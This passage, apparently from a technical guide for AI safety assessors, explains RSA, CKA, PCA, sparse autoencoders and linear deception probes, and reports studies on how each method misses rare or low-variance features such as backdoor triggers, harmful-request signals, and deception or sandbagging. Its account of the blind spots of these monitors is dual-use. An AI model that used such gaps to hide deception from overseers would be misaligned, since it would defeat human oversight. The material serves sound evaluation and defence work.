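The joint model's squared distances correlate at 10/√101 (about 0.995) with the easy-only model's, but at only 1/√101 (about 0.10) with the hard-only model's. By this score, the joint model is almost identical to the easy-only model, which does not compute the hard feature at all. When both features are rescaled to equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 with each model.

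The exact figures depend on the version of RSA. Correlating the distances themselves gives 0.97 and 0.20, while correlating their ranks gives 0.89 and 0.45. The rank correlations would be the same if the variances were 1.1 and 1, because the order of the distances would not change. Using ranks therefore limits the effect of a very strong feature but exaggerates a slight difference.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard one. They also found that networks trained on the same hard features looked less like one another than like networks that computed only easy features from the same inputs. The 2024 experiments gave similar results with other distance measures and with ranks.

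Networks with the same hard task look so different partly because of unequal variance and partly because they can encode the task in incompatible ways. In the two encodings of XOR described earlier, for example, the inputs that are furthest apart in one encoding have identical activations in the other. Both networks compute XOR without error, but their squared distances across the six pairs of different inputs have a correlation of −1. Each network's squared distances have a correlation of 0 with those of a network that only copies X, so by this measure each is more similar to that network than to the other XOR network.

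This also affects a common way of judging scores. Neuroscientists often measure how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's and treat that as the highest score any model could achieve. An assessor might do the same with two training runs of the same model. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that two systems may fail to predict each other's activity because they encode an important feature differently. A third model could then reach the supposed maximum without encoding that feature.

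### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is now a common choice for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the two models' centred activations for the same n inputs, one input per row. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The numerator measures how strongly each dimension of one model varies together with each dimension of the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

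When this is rewritten in terms of principal components, each pair of components, one from each model, contributes their squared correlation multiplied by both of their variances. CKA gives the joint model the same scores as RSA on squared distances, 0.995 with the easy-only model and 0.10 with the hard-only one. CKA is 0.20 between the two XOR networks and 0.45 between either of them and the network that copies X.

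The effect can be extreme in a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, one direction holds about 93% of the variance and the next holds only 0.7%. If two models with this distribution of variance shared only the first component, their CKA would still be above 0.999.

Regression and CKA can therefore give opposite results. Regression from the joint model to the hard-only model fits perfectly, yet CKA between them falls towards 0 as the easy feature's variance grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that a CKA near 1 guarantees a good regression fit, but even a perfect fit does not guarantee a high CKA.

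Related similarity scores have similar biases, so agreement between two of them is weak confirmation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that SVCCA discards low-variance directions as noise before comparing representations. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a brain-imaging study, CKA and RSA results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, but CKA favoured a region where a few components dominate.

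*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the activations being compared. Two models with identical activations at layer 20 on every tested input would therefore get a perfect score, even if their later layers used those activations differently.

### Checking what a summary leaves out

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², to estimate how many directions carry substantial variance. The ratio is 1.2 for the joint model and at most 1.15 for layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Values this close to 1 are a quick warning that PCA plots and similarity scores reflect little more than one direction.

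The assessor should then remove the leading components and repeat the analysis, as the same paper does before running RSA. If two models stop looking alike, the original score came from those components. The assessor should also examine later components, since the components with the most variance may not be the ones that determine the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the main variance directions and the direction that favours the model's chosen next token. At the final layer of instruction-tuned models, this angle was roughly 73 to 82 degrees. Random directions in such a large space would be nearly 90 degrees apart, so the result suggests only a weak connection between variance and output.

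Whitening, which rescales every component to equal variance, worked well in the RSA example because both dimensions carried a feature. Suppose the joint model also has 98 directions of random noise, each with variance 0.01. The noise barely affects the distances before whitening but dominates them afterwards, and the correlation with the hard-only model falls to 0.07, below the original 0.10.

Small samples make this worse. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated variances in a layer with 2,048 dimensions from 600 prompts. Centred activations for 600 prompts can vary along at most 599 directions, so the other 1,449 appear to have no variance, and whitening would divide by zero. They added 0.001 to the variance in every direction, which prevents the division by zero and limits how much whitening amplifies the weakest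 directions. Since researchers choose this constant, an assessor should report the result for several values.

It also helps to vary the number of components and plot the model's behaviour at each setting. Salfati's results for GPT-2 show that it is not safe to choose the number of components by a fixed share of variance. If a feature appears only at the fourth component, as in the small network, accuracy jumps suddenly at that point on the inputs that need the feature.

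However, the test set has to include those inputs. An assessor should find the components on one set of inputs, then compare the simplified model with the original on a second set that differs in ways that matter for deployment, such as language, length or topic. This was the only check that exposed the gaps in the bracket models. None of these checks can reveal a feature that no test input activates.

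### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Similarity scores can miss the loss of a low-variance feature, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use them to show that an update preserved a model's safe behaviour, or that safety training changed only what it should. Suppose the old and new versions share an easy feature with variance 10, but the new version has lost a hard feature with variance 1 and gained an unrelated one of the same variance. CKA between them is still 100/101, or 0.99, even if the lost feature was "this request is harmful".

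Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, on mathematics, code and general reasoning, with no harmful examples. Both models kept their reasoning ability, but the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger one. Four other runs, on larger Qwen models and two other model families, did not show this combination.

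The researchers computed CKA between the old and new versions at every layer, separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Comparing the two prompt types was more informative than the score on harmful prompts alone, which was 0.94 at layer 19 of the smaller model and which an assessor could easily read as "nearly unchanged". At layer 23, CKA was 0.82 on harmful prompts and 0.92 on harmless ones, so the distance 1 − CKA was more than twice as large for harmful prompts. The last layer changed far more, but about equally for both types (0.46 and 0.47). The ratio of the two distances is unreliable in early layers, where both are close to zero.

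A follow-up experiment gives some reason to trust the layers the CKA ratio picked out. In the 7B model, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning while penalising movement along a refusal direction in layers 15 to 19, and the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell to 11%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 reduced that share only from 20% to 19%, and the researchers had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32 to bring it back to 10%. The ratio had therefore found relevant layers in both models but missed some in the 3B model.

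Scores like these need a baseline. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shuffled one model's prompts so that they no longer matched the other's, then recomputed CKA. The real scores were higher than the shuffled ones for every pair among four model families. This test is easy to pass, since even models from different companies pass it. When comparing a model before and after an update, a better baseline is the score between versions that differ only in random seed, or between the old version and a copy given harmless training of similar length.

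*Skin-Deep* uses a contrastive form of PCA to look directly for what safety training changed. It finds the direction v that maximises vᵀ(Σ_new − αΣ_old)v, where Σ_new and Σ_old are the covariance matrices of the safety-trained and base models. The constant α, set to 100, penalises directions that already varied in the base model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) instead applies SVD to the differences between activations for harmful and harmless instructions in versions of Llama 2 7B. After latent adversarial training, which adds perturbations inside the model, two components explained about 75% of the variance in those differences, more than in the comparison models. The differences were therefore more concentrated in a few directions, but the remaining 25% of the variance could still affect refusals.

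In Lee and colleagues' tests, the variance a component explained did not reliably indicate its effect on refusal. They defined a refusal direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The ordinary principal component closest to this direction was the first in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, the third in Llama-3.1 and the ninth in Mistral-v0.3. Removing the first component from Llama-3.1 during generation reduced refusals of harmful requests from 14% to 2%, while removing the refusal direction had no effect. In Qwen-2.5, removing the first component made almost no difference, but removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 86% to 68%. Removing the leading contrastive component had no detectable effect in either model. An assessor who uses PCA to find what safety training changed should therefore treat components, including some that explain little variance,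 as candidates to test by removal.

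## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

When a model stores features in superposition, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Principal component analysis cannot recover them all, because it finds at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary can have more directions than the layer has dimensions, and they need not be orthogonal. Researchers call the entries latents, and a latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

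*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE latents from the small model Pythia-70M scored higher on interpretability than directions found by baseline methods. Researchers have since trained SAEs on far larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### How an SAE works

For an activation x, the encoder computes one number zⱼ for each latent, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from these numbers:

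z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or active at some positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent and has length 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ]

where E averages over the training activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Without the fixed length of 1, the network could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

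Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input instead of using a penalty. BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent.

Latents come without names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a common automated procedure. A language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score.

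An assessor has to choose the layer, the number of latents (the width), the sparsity, the training data and the random seed, all of which affect what the SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens for a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active at a time, and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. An assessor of a model this size therefore has time to train several SAEs with different choices.

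### Which features win a latent

The loss function determines which features are worth a latent. In an idealised case, the features have separate directions at right angles to one another, and the biases play no role. A feature appears in a share p of inputs, always with strength a. If no latent represents it, each appearance adds a² to the loss. If a latent points along it and is active at strength z, each appearance adds (a − z)² + λz instead. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves, on average,

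p(a² − λa + λ²/4) = p(a − λ/2)²

when a exceeds λ/2. When a is smaller than that, the best setting is z = 0 and the latent saves nothing. With λ = 0.4:

| Feature | Frequency p | Strength a | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 0.1 | 2 | 0.324 |
| Rare and strong | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.000324 |
| Common and weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Common and very weak | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 |

With only two latents, the autoencoder represents the common strong feature and the common weak one. It leaves out the rare feature, even though that feature is more than six times as strong as the weak one when it appears. The formula does not include a feature's effect on the model's behaviour, so a hidden aim that appears in one input in 10,000 gets no extra weight for determining what the model does.

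When a feature is strong and rare, giving it a latent reduces the loss by nearly the feature's variance, p(1 − p)a². An SAE therefore favours high-variance features, as PCA does, and also leaves out features whose strength is below a cut-off. Complex features would be at a disadvantage in both methods, since they took up a much smaller share of the variance in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks. The penalty also shrinks the activations of the remaining latents. The common weak feature has strength 0.3, for example, but its latent activates at only 0.1. TopK SAEs have neither the shrinkage nor the fixed cut-off, but they still leave out a weak feature on any input where k stronger latents are active.

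Adding latents helps capture rare features but not very weak ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that an extra latent can still reduce the loss as long as some activation in the training data lies further than λ/2 (in the notation above) from its reconstruction, even if that activation occurs only once. Frequency therefore matters because the number of latents is limited, but the cut-off for strength remains however many latents are added.

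Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a related result for SAEs without an L1 penalty. If the activations are sparse sums of features and the sparsity setting is suitable, larger SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. The guarantee covers features whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of the features that do not fit in the SAE.

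Even when a dictionary has room for a rare feature, training may end before the feature is learned. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the updates to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature appears. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, then under plain gradient descent the slowest part of a dictionary of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. In an idealised analysis of Adam, the usual training algorithm, the factor is still at least 128.

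### Splitting and absorption

When an SAE has too few latents, one latent may cover several features. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE of width 4,096 that responds both to mathematical transforms and to the *Transformers* films. In an SAE of width 131,072, separate latents cover these meanings.

The opposite problem is splitting, in which a general latent in a small SAE is replaced by narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, the larger SAE may have latents for geometry and topology but none for mathematics as a whole. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. A latent for words that start with S, for example, may not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" already encodes the first letter.

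The L1 penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a general feature and a narrower one have perpendicular directions and a strength of 2 each, and the narrower one appears only with the general one. With λ = 0.4, two separate latents add 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 to the loss whenever both features are present. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can represent the pair at strength 2√2, or 2.83, which adds only 1.09. The general latent can then stay off for these inputs without raising the loss.

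This could mislead an assessor who relies on a single latent. If a latent for harmful requests coexists with a narrower one for requests about poisons, the general latent may not activate on requests about poisons, even if the model recognises that they are harmful. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

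Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent is active only when another latent is active. The lack of a general-to-specific hierarchy in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks one. Dorrell also checked 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, using the kind of text the SAE was trained on, and found no exceptions.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found 114,762 general-and-specific pairs in one SAE of width 131,072, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The two results are compatible because these SAEs used TopK, which does not penalize the total strength of active latents. In one case, the latent for words beginning with "a" matched its feature less well as the SAE grew, then better at the largest widths. The dip vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones. Peng and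 colleagues suggest that overly tight sparsity settings may be the main cause of splitting. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, so we don't yet know whether the same holds inside a chat model.

### Dead latents and the unexplained residue

Some latents are dead, meaning they never activate. The ReLU outputs zero for them on every input, so training provides no signal for improving them. Dead latents waste capacity, but modern training methods keep them rare. Korznikov and colleagues found that only 0.1% of latents in their trained SAEs were dead, but they counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one token in a million. That would include a working latent for a very rare backdoor trigger, so an assessor should examine latents counted as dead before discarding them.

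A larger concern is the residue, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct (x − x̂). According to Dorrell's analysis, an optimal SAE can leave a feature in the residue if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. If a feature appears only alongside an existing latent, the SAE has to merge it into that latent. Features that can accompany any topic, such as "this is a test", therefore seem more likely to remain in the residue than features tied to one subject.

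The usual measure of the residue can be badly misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined ten language models, in which a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer. If that direction's share is w₁ and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction, leaving 33% unexplained. Across the models in this comparison, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

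The problem also affects some released SAEs. The share left unexplained outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported share for Gemma Scope 2, but the two shares were nearly equal for the first Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope. The problem is much smaller at layers where no single direction dominates, such as the last layer of Pythia-1.4B.

### Disagreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs. SAEs therefore do not simply find the features that a model uses, since the runs would then have found the same ones.

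The most important latents can be less likely to recur from one run to another than latents chosen at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured importance as the increase in the model's prediction error when a latent is set to zero, and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

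An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction in a model's activations with one latent along that direction, or with several latents that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. For example, two equally active latents at 45 degrees on either side of the direction sum to a vector exactly along it. Each training run finds a different set of latents. When a researcher switches off one latent in such a set, the remaining components no longer cancel, and the resulting error makes the missing latent look important.

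An L1 penalty discourages these combinations, since the two latents in the example need 41% more total activation than a single aligned one. Adding a small penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised this share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in affected models. For an existing SAE, it helps if the ranking excludes latents that point partly along the dominant direction.

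These repairs concern the most important latents. Even with them, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred across the whole dictionary. The study appears to have counted only latents active on at least roughly one token in a thousand, so the figures provide little evidence about very rare features.

Two runs can also learn the same dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. Suppose three latents have directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Activating the first and third at strength 1 gives the same sum as activating only the second at strength 1. An SAE that allows two active latents can reconstruct that sum perfectly with either combination, and an assessor would read off different features in each case. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations.

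They also found that, for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. Allowing latents to take negative values raised that share to 63%.

Nelson and colleagues then tried a more powerful encoder that refines its answer in several steps. It raised the overlap to 99.7% on artificial data with randomly drawn features. On Pythia-160M, it gave the best reconstruction of any version they tested but reduced the overlap to 37.5%. Success on artificial data therefore does not guarantee success on a real model, and better reconstruction can come with less stable results.

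### Tests on data with known features

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so agreement between SAE runs cannot show whether they found the right ones. Researchers therefore build artificial activations from features they have chosen and check how many an SAE recovers.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 20 seeds for each of ten settings. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The SAEs achieved nearly perfect reconstruction, but in the best setting they recovered an average of only 3.6% of the features. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method across a wider range of settings, had a best average of 4.6%.

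The latents were well below the threshold. In the typical run, half of the features had no latent with a cosine similarity above about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the setting. For comparison, the best of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would reach about 0.35. The SAEs also had 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features, so they rebuilt the activations from many small pieces instead of a few correct ones. Doubling the training time in one setting made no real difference. All 20 seeds in each setting ended up with nearly the same loss, so runs can have similar losses while all of them miss most of the features.

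These results probably overstate the problem for current methods. Plascencia used the oldest SAE design, and every run had the same set of true directions. Eight active features is also quite a lot for 64 dimensions. In the best setting, about 13% of features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so the strict threshold accounts for part of the low score.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four newer SAE designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched any latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

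The team then gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The loss-saving formula predicts this pattern.

TopK is not a general solution, however, because its performance depends on how many latents it keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 features in which TopK's feature recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when this number rose from 20 to 50.

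Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND to address the problem of rare features. For each input, it adjusts the active latents over several steps instead of using an encoder. A latent that already accounts for part of the activation then makes overlapping latents less likely to be used. BeFOND also rescales dictionary updates to compensate for rarity. Under idealised conditions, this makes rare and common features equally fast to learn.

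In a test on artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered the dictionary better than the SAE designs it was compared with, and it was better at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. This suggests that part of the failure on rare features comes from how SAEs learn, and that better algorithms can reduce it. However, BeFOND needs more computation per input, and the test used exactly one latent per feature, which an assessor cannot arrange for a real model.

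On Gemma-2-2B, the best single BeFOND latent identified a concept with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary SAE design trained on the same amount of data. On a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best ordinary design scored 0.748. Neither test measures rare features, and both are among the benchmarks that Korznikov and colleagues question.

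### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs score on standard benchmarks when they cannot learn properly. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B. The first had random, fixed latent directions. The second had a random, fixed encoder, so chance determined which inputs activated a latent. In the third, the latent directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

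These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A high score on these tests therefore does not show that an SAE has found the model's features.

The third baseline, which produced most of the close results, is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target initially at right angles to it. The stricter baselines did worse. With fully fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. One SAE with fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues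 present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, the latents had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model, although the random model had learned nothing about language. Text is made of distinct, sparse items, and even a random network preserves some of that structure in its activations.

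Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. An assessor who finds a latent for deception should therefore check that it responds to deception in many different wordings, not just to words such as "lie".

### What SAEs can add to an assessment

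The main argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concerns nobody anticipated. An SAE needs only activations, whereas a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must first think of the feature. An assessor can run an SAE on transcripts in which a model behaved strangely and on ordinary transcripts, rank the latents by how much more often they are active in the first group, and read the passages that activate the highest-ranked ones. If one of these latents responds to text about concealing mistakes, the assessor has a hypothesis that wasn't in any test plan. Developers have used SAEs this way to assess models before release.

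Sparse autoencoders recover features unevenly, but this is less of a problem when an assessor uses them to look for leads. The search can be worthwhile even if it finds only a tenth of the features, as long as the assessor confirms each lead separately and does not treat the absence of other leads as evidence of safety. If the assessor already knows which concern to test for, the natural comparison is with a plain probe.

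Some evidence also suggests that SAEs find real structure. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models. About 70% of the latent directions at width 4,096 had a match at every larger width. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components.

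These figures look much better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds, but the studies used different models and made different comparisons. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, latents for more common features were more likely to persist, so the stable part of a dictionary probably consists mainly of common features. Someone assessing rare behaviour needs the least help with those.

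### Checks on an SAE analysis

Training with several seeds is the easiest check. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding a feature, at least one of five runs would find it 83% of the time. In practice, runs share a loss function and training data, so they are not independent, and all of them can miss a feature that reduces the loss only slightly. Extra seeds therefore help most with features that some runs find and others miss. The assessor should compare both the latents' directions and which latents are active on the inputs of interest, and should treat a latent that appears in only one run as tentative until an intervention confirms it.

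Comparing autoencoders of several widths helps to expose feature splitting and absorption. If a general latent disappears at a larger width, the assessor should look for more specific latents that are active on the same inputs and examine them as a group. Repeating the analysis with a looser sparsity constraint shows whether the general latent returns.

Training data should include material that resembles the situations being assessed, such as long agentic tasks, attempts at manipulation, and tests of the model. By the formula above, raising a feature's frequency from 0.0001 to 0.1 makes its latent a thousand times more valuable. The assessor does not need to know exactly which feature to look for, but the data must activate it. If a feature activates only on a specific trigger, the autoencoder cannot learn it from data that lacks that trigger.

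Suitable data also makes labels more reliable. Dorrell applied the SAE for GPT-2 small, which was trained on English web text, to other kinds of text. A latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in computer code. Code and text in French and German also produced pairs of latents in which one was active only when the other was. An optimal dictionary for those texts would contain no such pairs, so counting them is a way to test, with little compute, whether an SAE with an L1 penalty suits new data.

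The assessor should also inspect the residue and report how much variance remains unexplained after removing the dominant direction, with separate figures for ordinary and safety-relevant inputs. A much larger residue on the safety-relevant inputs suggests that the dictionary covers them poorly. Reading the inputs with the largest residue may show what they have in common. The assessor can also test for a known feature by training a probe on the residue. If the probe can still detect harmful requests there, the latents have captured that feature incompletely at best.

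Finally, the assessor can replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the model behaves differently. If the model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when running on the reconstruction, the latents leave out something that refusal depends on. The reconstruction might also disrupt the model more generally, so it is worth repeating the test with random changes to the activations that are as large as the reconstruction error.

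## Training probes for known safety and reliability concerns

Probes suit concerns an assessor can already name, such as lying or invented citations. Because a probe is trained on labeled examples, it can find features that explain too little variance for principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to pick up. Probes also need little compute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting with simple methods such as probes and adding complexity only when they fail.

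### Building a deception probe

Many recent deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The first step is to define the concern, and deception is harder to define than it may seem. Cooney, Africa and Irving define a lie narrowly in *Did you lie?* (2026), as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By that definition, a model that mistakenly gives a wrong date is not lying, and neither is one that has sincerely adopted a false belief while playing a role.

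The next step is to build contrasting examples, which should differ in the concern and in as little else as possible. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that uses each factual statement twice, both times as the model's reply. One system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe can only use differences in the activations that the system prompt caused. The researchers also discard the last five tokens, so the activations come from text like "The blue whale is the", before the wording reveals whether the statement is true.

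The assessor must also choose a layer and token positions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying these choices. The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token positions. Results on Llama 3.3 70B were similar. But on Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, so an early layer could still do much worse.

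Let h be the activations at the chosen layer, averaged over the chosen tokens. A logistic probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and p is the estimated probability that the example is deceptive. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones. The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training set.

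This last term also makes the probe recover features somewhat unevenly again. If a feature moves the activations by a distance d, the probe needs a weight of g/d in that direction to change w·h + b by g, which adds a penalty of λg²/d². In Lampinen and colleagues' basic network, the hard feature moved the activations about a third as far as the easy one, so the penalty for relying on it would be about ten times as large. If a strong feature such as topic happens to match the labels, the probe will tend to use it instead of a weaker feature that the assessor cares about.

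The assessor sets a threshold above which the probe flags a reply, often the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. Small errors in setting this threshold can distort the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 96% recall on a set of role-playing scenarios, at a supposed false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, although the probe scores each reply by averaging its token scores. With the threshold set on reply averages, recall fell to 73.2%. Reporting AUROC as well is useful because it does not depend on the threshold.

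The final test of a probe should use a different kind of data from the training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default prompts, and on none of these datasets, averaged 0.689. A near-perfect score on held-out examples from the same source is therefore easy to get and gives little reason to trust the probe on other kinds of data.

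### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in its original tests, on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). The probe did less well in later tests on other models and other lies.

On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and its instructions allow it to omit or play down facts. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. The default probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

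They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best probe for each dataset scored 0.797 on average, while the best single probe for all of them averaged 0.721. The first figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing the test results. When they split a dataset in half, the same probe scored highest on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. An assessor should therefore choose a probe for the specific kind of deception being assessed, but needs some examples of that kind to check that the probe suits it.

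*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why probes fail to transfer. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Those components therefore contained the information needed to classify the new datasets, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not generalize to them.

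Using labels from the new datasets, Yoo and Skapars found sets of 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-playing nearly closed the gap. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked far less well on these two datasets. They also had a language model read the examples at both extremes of each component and judge which contrasts would carry over. Training on the 19 components it rated highest raised AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. This approach needs no labels from the new situation, which assessors usually lack.

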